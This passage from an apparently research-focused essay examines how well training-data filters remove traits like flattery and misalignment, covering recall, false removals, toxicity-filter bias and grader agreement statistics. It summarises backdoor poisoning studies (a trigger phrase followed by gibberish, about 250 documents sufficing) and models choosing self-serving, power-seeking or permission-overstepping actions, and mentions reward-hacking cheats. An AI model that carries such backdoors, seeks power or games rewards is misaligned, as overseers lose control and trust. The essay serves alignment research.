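Chance could also plausibly explain the 6-point gap. Sampling error in the answers probably didn't cause it, since with about 800 answers per model the gap's standard error is only about 1.4 points. But there were only eight different questions, and Rosser and Lee give one figure per method and mention no repeated training runs. In the agent study described earlier, the rate of destructive choices varied almost sevenfold between runs of the same setup, so a twofold difference between two single runs isn't surprising. The difference between random removal and the language-model judge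 is much more reliable.

Random removal roughly halved the number of risky examples but left their share of the dataset at about 50%. Misalignment fell from 18.7% to 13.9%. It should have stayed at 18.7% if only the share of risky examples mattered, or fallen to about 9% if it were proportional to their number. The result lies between the two, although the smaller dataset probably also meant less training overall.

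Misalignment that remains after filtering can come from sources other than missed examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning models on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned with one set and 4.5% with the other. A researcher who found a similar rate after filtering could easily blame the filter for misalignment that would have appeared anyway. Rosser and Lee avoid this problem because their model trained only on ordinary chats gave no misaligned answers.

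### Whether the number or the share matters

The strongest evidence that the number of examples matters comes from work on deliberate sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

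With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

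If ordinary traits behaved like this, a filter would need more than 97.5% recall to cut 10,000 examples to below 250, and more than 99.975% to cut a million that far. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues proposed reached 98% recall with 44% precision and removed over 8% of the training data. If those rates held throughout the corpus, roughly 700 of every million documents were ones the classifier should have removed but missed.

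Flattery probably does not work like a trigger phrase, however. The trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so no clean document teaches the model to follow it with anything but gibberish. Honest replies to similar requests do teach the model not to flatter, so the share of flattering replies among comparable ones should matter more. The poisoned documents also followed a single pattern, whereas the examples that a filter misses tend to vary and often show the behavior only weakly.

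Even for triggered behaviors, the number of examples left behind isn't the only thing that matters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They also report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not persist after the models were trained as assistants, although the models in those tests were fairly small.

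A small number of examples can also matter without a trigger. In *Countdown-Code*, about 190 cheats were enough to start a habit that reinforcement learning then amplified. A filter with 90% recall would have left about 19 of them. Nobody has tested whether 19 would be enough, but they might well be, since reinforcement learning rewards cheats that work.

Experiments on learning facts suggest the opposite. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A larger model's accuracy rose from near zero at 30% to about 80% at 40%.

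More training barely improved recall. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the smaller model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The jumps also appeared in the models' loss, so they were not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A model that can't store everything does best to store whatever reduces its average loss most. If biographies are a small enough part of the data, using capacity for web text always reduces the loss more, and the model learns almost no biographies. Larger models have capacity to spare, so the critical share falls as models grow.

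The biography result doesn't really contradict the poisoning result, because a model needs far less capacity to learn one trigger phrase than to learn hundreds of thousands of biographies. It is encouraging for someone filtering out a large body of facts, since even a filter with moderate recall might push those facts below the critical share. But a filter that works on a small model for this reason could fail on a larger one trained on the same retained set.

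Gu and colleagues also found that when biographies made up a low share of the training data, models memorized more if they were trained on a random subset of the biographies, with each one repeated more often. A developer who replaces deleted documents with repeats of the remaining ones, as Tice and colleagues did, might therefore strengthen the effect of any documents the filter missed.

Emergent misalignment also seems to depend on the share of bad data, but studies disagree about how large that share must be. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per run, between 10% and 90% of them incorrect. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and in coding it never became noticeable. Rosser and Lee, by contrast, found that 18.7% of answers were misaligned when half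 the data was risky advice.

The two studies used different data and judges, which may explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues also contradict themselves. In their results, they describe the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant, but in their discussion they report that dangerous and misaligned answers rose tenfold over the same range. I think their paper makes a threshold plausible, but I would not rely on the 75% figure.

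A model may change internally even when its measured behavior stays the same as more examples are left in the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) identified a feature inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a toxic character. In some cases this feature became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Examples that a filter misses could therefore bring a model closer to the point where it shows the behavior, and later training could take it past that point.

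Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for filtering, because filters are more likely to miss subtle errors. But the difference may partly reflect the scoring, since models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd answers, which the grader treated as incoherent.

### Noisy labels and larger models

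Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of larger models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

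The token classifier behind the larger figure disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so a filter can make many mistakes and still have a very large effect.

Further mistakes do matter, as the experiment with randomly flipped labels showed. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the chance of a flip is r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If labels are 89% accurate and each has a 5% chance of being flipped, the error rate rises from 11% to about 15%. The first small increases damaged the filter most, and each further increase mattered less. This resembles the early saturation in the Spanish experiment. But flipped labels also cause ordinary text to be deleted, so the missed medical tokens may not account for all of the damage.

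A filter with an 11% error rate works well, yet a few more errors added at random hurt it a lot, probably because the classifier's own errors are mostly borderline cases. A passing mention of an illness in a news story, for example, teaches a model little medicine. Random flips are as likely to affect clear-cut medical text as any other text, so they put some of the most informative tokens back into the training data. Shilov and colleagues also chose their missed stories without regard to content. Such experiments probably overstate the harm from a real classifier's misses when those misses are weak examples, but they would understate it for a trait whose subtle examples are the most influential.

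Rathi and Radford suggest compensating for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. They removed different shares of all tokens and found that more aggressive filtering gave a better tradeoff between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, provided the model was large enough to learn the remaining subjects from less text. Performance on other subjects still suffered.

Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale may be compatible with the poisoning result, though the two appear to conflict. They gave larger models more training data, so the number of missed medical tokens grew too. If a constant number of examples were enough at any model size, the filter should have become less effective. But medical knowledge consists of many separate facts, and even a large model can't learn most of them from a few hundred documents. Rathi and Radford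 also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

### What a null result supports at a given recall

If the original data contains N trait examples and the filter has a recall of R, filtering leaves (1 − R)N of them. If the behavior doesn't change after filtering, and the examples removed by mistake had no effect of their own, then the behavior is roughly constant between N and (1 − R)N trait examples. The result gives no direct information about what happens with fewer than (1 − R)N.

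For the running example with 10,000 flattering examples, a precise null result would support the following:

| Recall | Range tested | What the result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10,000 to 5,000 | A large linear effect | A threshold or saturation point below 5,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 to 1,000 | A threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 | Saturation by 1,000 examples |
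| 99% | 10,000 to 100 | Saturation that needs several hundred examples | Learning from 100 examples or fewer |
| 100% | 10,000 to 0 | Any sizeable effect of the trait | Causes other than the trait |

The precision of the measurement matters as much as the filter's recall. Suppose the 95% interval for the filter effect runs from −6 to +6 points. On the earlier saturation curve, a filter with 90% recall lowers flattery by about 5 points, so this experiment would probably miss a trait that causes all of the model's flattery. With 99% recall, the drop would be 33 points, which the experiment would almost certainly detect. Raising recall from 90% to 99% can therefore strengthen a null result more than running many more tests on the same two models.

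A null result from a filter with 90% recall supports the claim that cutting the flattering examples in this dataset tenfold doesn't make this model flatter less. To claim that flattering examples play no part in the behavior, a researcher also needs some evidence about how the model behaves when almost none of them remain.

Researchers can test whether the examples a filter missed could sustain a behavior by starting with data that they know lacks the trait, adding about as many trait examples as the filter probably missed, and training a model on the mixture. If the model doesn't show the behavior, the missed examples alone probably couldn't have sustained it. If it does, the behavior's survival after filtering is weak evidence about whether it depends on the trait. The added examples should resemble the ones that the filter misses, because a model may learn more or less from 1,000 gushing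 compliments than from 1,000 faint ones.

Counting the relevant examples can sometimes make one explanation unlikely without another training run. In the OLMo experiment, only about 50 conversations paired "valid" with a word like "feelings". Even if the filter had missed half of them, only about 25 would have remained, so they probably don't explain why the model's habit didn't change. Vaguer kinds of reassurance could still explain it, because the filter could have missed many more of those.

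## What wrongly removed examples do to the result

The flattery filter wrongly removed 19,800 examples, more than twice as many as it correctly removed. These examples aren't a random sample of the data, because the classifier labeled them as flattery and most of them probably resemble it. Retraining on the filtered data therefore tests the combined effect of removing flattery and removing other text that resembles it.

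High rates of wrong removal occur in practice. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines filters that delete training problems too similar to a model's test questions. At one fairly loose threshold, reviewers found that 52 of 59 sampled removals (88%) were mistakes. Some of the wrongly removed problems were related to a test question but distinct from it, and others were unrelated. The paper doesn't treat the 88% as an estimate for the whole dataset.

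Choosing a filter's errors at random can hide how wrong removals affect the result. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, wrong removals mainly left the filtered model with less English to learn from. A real classifier would be more likely to delete particular English stories, such as ones full of Spanish names.

### What toxicity filters removed by mistake

The best-documented wrong removals come from filters for toxic text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web text whose creators had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and slurs. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The word list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labeled as African American English and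 32% of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled as White-aligned English.

Word lists also tend to remove long documents, which have more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that the list cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average removed document was more than three times as long as the average document that stayed.

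Wrongly removing examples in this way can change the trained model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) retrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 without the documents that an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated as most toxic. Their strictest threshold kept only 22% of the documents and lowered the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%. But their methods for reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in those groups' dialects.

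Even a perfect filter would have some side effects. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), toxicity filtering also makes models worse at recognizing toxic text, presumably because they were trained on less of it.

Later studies found similar problems in newer filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups less well represented. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is still often underrepresented in open training datasets.

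The text a filter wrongly removes depends on how the filter works. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions, slightly less than the 5.7% of cisgender mentions it flagged. Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. But the researchers had oversampled sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the remaining 11.5% is not an estimate of the filters' precision.

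*SLAyiNG* (2025) examined how well a small model predicted queer slang. The model's performance on a term was related to the quality scores of sentences containing it, but not significantly to their toxicity scores. Quality filters may therefore have hurt performance more than the toxicity filters that people suspect.

### Filtering out discussion of AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether AI systems behave badly partly because their training data contains so many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for one of them.

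Their filter was a list of nearly 700 terms. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "LLM", were enough to flag a document alone. Others worked in pairs, so the filter flagged any document that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data. The researchers replaced the flagged data with randomly chosen repeats from the retained set.

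They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action is usually the one that protects the AI or gives it more power. The models chose it this often:

| Source of the questions | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles and podcasts about AI safety (2,671 questions) | 45% | 31% |
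| An AI safety textbook (1,503 questions) | 40% | 22% |

The standard errors are only one or two points, but they measure variation between eight versions of the prompt, not between training runs. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, at about $35,000 each. The difference also shrank after both models received the same assistant training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates on the first set of questions were then 34% and 28%.

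According to an appendix, the researchers checked the filter on 529 labeled documents, 230 of which portrayed misaligned AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Because they built the list around these documents, catching all 230 is weaker evidence of high recall than catching 230 new ones would be. Most of the 230 also came from AI safety writing or from web pages with science-fiction terms. Recall on ordinary web text is probably lower.

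Tice and colleagues give no figure for precision, but the filter clearly removed a lot besides negative portrayals of AI. The terms that triggered it most often included "machine learning" and "neural networks", and the flagged documents covered software, ecology and the military, among other subjects. One example in the appendix is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on professional networking but also contains a remark that humans would be in permanent conflict with any equally intelligent species.

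The researchers chose recall over precision because they wanted to be confident that most discussion of AI was gone. They call this kind of filter unsuitable for production use, but argue that it suits their scientific question, which is whether discussion of AI in pretraining affects alignment at all. They report that the filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on standard benchmarks, averaging 48% against 49%.

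### What caused the drop

This defense works if the claim is about any discussion of AI, because an article on neural networks is then a correct removal and only stray documents, such as the ecology ones, are false positives. But Tice and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that descriptions of *misaligned* AI make models less aligned. For that claim, the article on neural networks is a false positive too, and the filter may have removed far more neutral text than negative text.

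The researchers' other experiments somewhat support the narrower claim. They added synthetic documents about misaligned AI, equal to about 1% of the unfiltered data. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions, which the documents were written to match, and stayed at 40% on the textbook questions. When the researchers instead concentrated such documents in a short extra stage at the end of training, the rates rose to 74% and 68%. So negative portrayals can make a model choose worse actions, but these experiments don't measure how much of the 14-point drop came from removing the negative portrayals already on the web.

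Removing neutral discussion could have contributed by leaving the model with little idea of what an AI is. Tice and colleagues say the filtered model is probably ignorant of how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations, and its answers on personality tests were closer to random. Random guessing can't explain the main result, since it would give 50% on a choice between two actions. But a model that knows little about AI might answer these questions as if they were about a person, and most text about people probably favors honesty over seizing power. In that case, any thorough removal of AI discussion would have worked, whether or not the discussion was negative.

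The replacement text seems a less likely cause. It was made up of repeated ordinary web documents, about one for every ten in the retained set, and there is no obvious reason why training on those twice would change a model's choices. But nobody has tested this.

Part of the difference may come from the baseline model, which was pretrained in an earlier project by O'Brien and colleagues and had the strongest tendency of any model in the study to choose an answer by its position. The researchers averaged over both orders of the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Suppose the baseline picked the first option 60% of the time, which is at the edge of the range the paper reports for most prompts, and the filtered model had no such tendency. That alone would explain about 4 of the 14 points.

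The filter's effect also depended on what else was in the data. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI throughout training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the filtered model 4%. When they added such documents only at the end, the filtered model did slightly worse, choosing the misaligned action 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that the extra benefit of filtering doesn't justify its complexity or the risk of losing useful data.

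### Controls that separate the explanations

Further training runs can separate the effect of the trait from the effects of the wrong removals. For the flattery filter, which flags 28,800 replies, four controls would be useful:

| Control | Training data | Result expected if flattery is the cause | What that result rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random removal | The original data minus 28,800 random replies | Flattery barely falls | The smaller dataset as the cause |
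| Same-topic removal | The original data minus 28,800 warm, honest replies | Flattery barely falls | A general loss of warmth as the cause |
| Adding back | The filtered data plus the 19,800 wrongly removed replies | Flattery stays low | The loss of those replies as the cause |
| Matched replacement | The filtered data plus an honest reply on a similar subject for each deleted one | Flattery stays low | A change in the mix of subjects as the cause |

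Random removal is the easiest control and the least informative about false positives. It deletes about 3% of the warm replies and 3% of everything else, so the mix of topics and styles hardly changes. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, this control would replace a random 9.3% of the documents with repeats. That would test the effect of the replacement text but could not separate the effect of removing negative portrayals of AI from that of removing neutral ones.

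To test whether the result came from removing negative portrayals of AI or from removing documents about AI in general, a researcher could delete neutral documents about AI and keep the negative ones. If misaligned choices still fell by about 14 points, the removal of negative portrayals would not be needed to explain the result. This control requires enough neutral documents to match the amount the filter deleted, and a reliable way to tell neutral documents from negative ones.

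Adding back the wrongly removed examples is the most direct test, and Rosser and Lee's version with refusals, described earlier, restored the correct removals instead. It needs reference labels only for the flagged examples, because any flattery that the filter missed is in the data either way. Labeling 28,800 replies is a lot of work but far less than labeling a million. With those labels, the researcher can also train a model without the wrongly flagged replies but with all the flattery. Together with the original and filtered models, that gives four combinations. With invented flattery rates, they might look like this:

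| | Caught flattery kept | Caught flattery removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wrongly flagged replies kept** | 40% | 26% |
| **Wrongly flagged replies removed** | 34% | 20% |

Of the 20-point filter effect, 14 points come from removing the flattery and 6 from the wrong removals. The 6 points are the term in the correction formula that couldn't be calculated from labels alone. The two effects add up in this example, but they may not in a real experiment, and the fourth model would show whether they do. For example, warm, honest replies might teach a model an alternative to flattery, in which case deleting them would make any flattery left in the data more influential.

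For pretraining data, a test that requires much less training than a new model might be enough. Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens of synthetic documents to the last billion tokens of training had a large effect. A researcher could take the filtered model and give copies of it a similar final stage containing flagged web documents, with negative portrayals of AI for one copy, neutral discussion for another and unrelated documents for a third. Each copy would need about 0.2% of the training of a new model. Late exposure may have stronger effects than the same text spread throughout training, but comparing the three copies would still be informative.

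The new text used in matched replacement has effects of its own. If Tice and colleagues had replaced the flagged documents with articles about helpful AI, misaligned choices would probably have fallen a lot, since adding about 1% of such text to unfiltered data cut them from 45% to 9%. So the replacement has to be neutral as well as on topic.

It is also hard to change only one thing about a document. *Social Priors* (2026) trains models on documents describing people who misuse AI, and uses Tice and colleagues' misaligned-AI discourse as a comparison. It matches the amount of training but notes that the two sets of documents also differ in genre, scenario and the models that wrote them, so it doesn't treat the comparison as a test of a single factor.

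*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs each request with two responses, one with an unwanted trait and one without it, so the researchers can change the response while keeping the request the same. They tested a method that puts an instruction in front of flagged examples during training instead of deleting them. Even when half of the examples that received the instruction were false positives, leakage of the trait into other situations only fell from about 22% to 20%. False positives may have had little effect because the flagged examples stayed in the data, so the result is only weak evidence about deleting them. Raising the false positive rate also reduced the number of examples with the trait, which could explain the small improvement.

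### Random removal in practice

*Alignment Forecasting* shows how much the details of a random-removal control matter. In the paper's filter, a language model reads a fine-tuning dataset and helps to forecast which bad behaviors the data would cause, and a classifier then deletes the examples that seem responsible. The researchers applied this filter to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's content checks. They measured how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 15 kinds of misbehavior.

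Their main control deleted half of the conversations at random. Of the four approaches they compared, it gave the worst result on three of four models, while the forecast-based filter gave the best result or tied for best on all four. But the control deleted 500 conversations and the filter deleted only 244, so the control might have done worse because it removed more data. The results therefore don't by themselves show that the filter had found the right examples.

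An appendix reports a fairer test that deletes 244 conversations at random. The figures are the rise in misaligned answers, in percentage points:

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | 244 removed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On a fourth model, every figure was 0.02 or less. The filter did better than random removal on two models but worse on GPT-4.1, where a second selection by the forecaster also did worse than random removal. The researchers therefore don't claim that choosing the right examples explains the improvement on every model.

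Deleting a random quarter of the data doubled the rise in misaligned answers for Qwen3.5-4B, adding 2 points, while the filter's benefit was only 1.1 points. Deleting random conversations should have no consistent effect of that size, so much of it is probably noise. The scoring method may add to this because it counts any decrease in misbehavior as zero, so chance decreases don't cancel out chance increases in the average. With this much noise, a single random deletion is a poor basis for comparison, and several would show how much the score varies by chance.

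The filter worked better when the data contained more bad examples. When the researchers replaced 100 of the 1,000 conversations with examples of sycophantic business advice, filtering cut the rise in misaligned answers by 26% on one model and 59% on another. Deleting half of the data at random, which leaves the share of bad examples at about 10%, didn't help.

In a less encouraging behavioral test, an AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge scored how concerning their behavior was from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered UltraChat data raised the score by 0.13, on the filtered data by 0.09 and on the randomly halved data by 0.21. Only the difference between the filtered and halved versions was statistically clear. Because the random halving removed twice as much data as the filter, that difference doesn't show that the filter removed the right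 conversations.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) has a more convincing random control. It tests a method that flags suspect examples for deletion from classifier training data containing wrong labels. In each of 22 settings, the researchers compared retraining without the flagged examples to retraining without an equal number of random ones, averaging five runs. Random deletion changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, and deleting the flagged examples gave better accuracy in every setting.

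In that study, a moderate number of wrong removals also did little visible harm. In 11 of the settings, 94% of the examples the new method deleted had wrong labels, compared with 85% for an older method, yet the retrained models were about equally accurate (90.2% and 90.3%). The older method may have made up for its mistakes by catching more wrong labels. Correctly labeled examples are also plentiful in such datasets, so losing some has little effect. Honest replies to someone fishing for praise may be much rarer, and a flattery filter is especially likely to delete them.

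## Whether the rubric defines one thing, and what agreement statistics show

Before adding wrongly removed replies back to the data, someone has to decide which removals were wrong. This is often easy. For example, a filter for flattery shouldn't delete a reply that only explains how to fill in a tax form. But careful readers may disagree about whether a reply is flattery if it begins "Great question!" and then answers the question well.

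Graders, whether people or models, disagree for two reasons. A grader may make a mistake through inattention or misreading, and would correct the label on a second look. Or the rubric may leave the case open, so that careful graders still disagree after rereading it. More careful labeling reduces mistakes but can't settle the open cases. If a rubric leaves many cases open, the filter's recall has no single value, because it depends on how those cases are labeled.

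### Two readings of "flattery"

Suppose a rubric says only to flag replies that flatter the user. One reader takes this to mean praise that the user's work doesn't deserve. Another takes it to mean any praise that isn't part of the answer, deserved or not, which includes openings like "Great question!" Suppose 15,000 of the million training examples have such an opening but no undeserved praise, and the filter deleted 12,000 of them. The two readers would then describe the same filter like this:

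| | Undeserved praise only | Any praise that isn't part of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples with the trait | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Correctly removed | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 19,800 | 7,800 |
| Recall | 90% | 84% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99.2% |
| Precision | 31% | 73% |

Under the broad reading of the rubric, the filter misses four times as many examples as under the narrow one, but it is more than twice as precise. The choice of reading also affects what the experiment tests, because deleting 12,000 polite openings is part of the treatment under the broad reading and a side effect under the narrow one.

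Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow more than one valid interpretation, so a rater may consider several labels reasonable. Their statistical model separates real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making raters choose one label when they think two are reasonable. If, when forced to choose one label, people usually label doubtful replies "not flattery" and a model usually labels them "flattery", the two will appear to disagree even if both would have accepted either label.

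Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that the usual forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with these fuller ratings. A filter's validation could use the same method with little extra work. In the flattery example, raters would mark the 15,000 openings as "either". If a labeler had to choose one label for each opening with no consistent rule, measured recall could range from 69%, if only the 3,000 openings the filter left in counted as flattery, to 95%, if only the 12,000 it deleted did. That range comes entirely from the rubric, so labeling more examples wouldn't narrow it.

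A rubric can also change while people use it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that helped them write grading criteria. The practitioners refined their criteria as they graded and went back to change earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift" and concluded that nobody can completely settle the criteria before seeing the outputs.

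The study was small and concerned product testing, but the same thing could easily happen with training data. A researcher who wrote a flattery rubric with gushing praise in mind may first encounter faint praise while labeling the validation sample. If the researcher then changes the definition but keeps the earlier labels, the measured recall will be based on two definitions. It would be safer to revise the rubric on a pilot batch, settle the wording, rerun the filter with the final version and then label new examples.

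### Four measures of agreement

Researchers usually test a rubric by having two or more graders label the same examples. They report several statistics:

- *Raw agreement* is the share of examples that two graders label the same way.
- *Cohen's kappa* adjusts raw agreement for chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders flagged examples at random at their actual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.
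- *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with ordered scales, such as Rosser and Lee's scores from −5 to +5, where it can treat a small difference as less serious than a large one. For two graders who give yes-or-no labels and flag equally often, it is almost the same as kappa.
- *Repeat-run consistency*, or test-retest reliability, is a model's agreement with itself when it labels the same examples again.

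Repeat-run consistency is the easiest kind of agreement to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Two of the models had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a strong bias toward answers in a particular position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose the first answer about half the time, but the rate for one of the two, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Similarly, a filter that missed the same faint praise on every run would be consistent but wrong.

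Agreement measured on one dataset may also not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa with the reference labels on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

### Why kappa falls when the trait is rare

Suppose two graders each have 90% recall and 98% specificity, and they make their mistakes independently. On a flattering example they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on any other example with probability 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961. If 1% of the examples are flattery, raw agreement is therefore about 96%. But each grader flags only 2.88% of examples, so two graders flagging at random would agree 0.0288² + 0.9712² = 94.4% of the time. Kappa is (0.959 − 0.944) / (1 − 0.944), or 0.27. If half the examples are flattery, the same graders have lower raw agreement and a much higher kappa:

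| | 1% flattery | 50% flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 89% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 94% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.78 |

A widely used scale calls the first kappa "fair" and the second "substantial", although the graders' error rates haven't changed. For two graders with equal error rates and independent mistakes, kappa works out as

kappa = J² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / [F × (1 − F)]

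where J is again recall + specificity − 1 and F is the share of examples that each grader flags. When the trait is rare, most of F consists of false flags. In a million examples, each grader wrongly flags 19,800, and the two seldom pick the same ones. Both graders flag about 8,500 examples, while only one of them flags another 40,600.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they almost always said yes and agreed on "no" for just one dog. When the researchers rebalanced the agreements to 27 yeses and 26 noes and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

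Language-model judges show the same pattern. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of outcomes in one dataset and 83.7% in another, but kappa was lower in the first (0.45) than in the second (0.49). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, reports kappas near or below zero between some judges and human annotators, and attributes them mainly to how rare violations are.

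Low kappas for rare traits still reflect real disagreement. The two flattery graders would delete largely different sets of examples, which matters to anyone planning to rely on one of them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where judges may lose track of what an agent has used. But the same grader could easily have a kappa of 0.27 on real training data and 0.78 on a balanced test set, so comparing the two is uninformative unless the flag rates are similar.

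Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label. For flagged examples this is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of examples both graders flag, b is the number only the first flags, and c is the number only the second flags. At 1% prevalence, the flattery graders' agreement is 30% on flagged examples and 98% on unflagged ones. At 50% prevalence, their agreement on flagged examples is 88%. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa doubles the raw agreement and subtracts 1. For the flattery graders it is 0.92 at 1% prevalence, even though they mostly disagree about which examples to delete.

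A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can also hide criteria with low agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three models with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". Whether a reply refers someone to help is probably easier to judge than whether it embellishes, though differences in how common the two faults were could also contribute to the gap.

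Kappa also can't distinguish slips from different readings of the rubric. The two readers of "flattery" described earlier would agree on 98.5% of examples but have a kappa of only 0.57, even if neither ever slipped. The direction of their disagreements is a better clue. All 15,000 disagreements are examples that only the broad reader flags, whereas slips by two similar graders would go both ways about equally often.

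McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance is larger than chance would explain. The statistical model in *Skewed Score* can also relate scores to properties of the grader and the item, such as the length of a reply. But a one-sided pattern can also mean that one grader is careless, so someone still has to read a sample of the disputed examples.

### Models that make the same mistakes

High agreement doesn't show that graders are accurate, because they may make the same errors. If the two flattery graders made exactly the same mistakes instead of independent ones, their kappa would rise from 0.27 to 1, but each would still have 90% recall and 98% specificity. Two graders that flagged the same half of the flattery and nothing else would also have a kappa of 1, but their recall would be only 50%.

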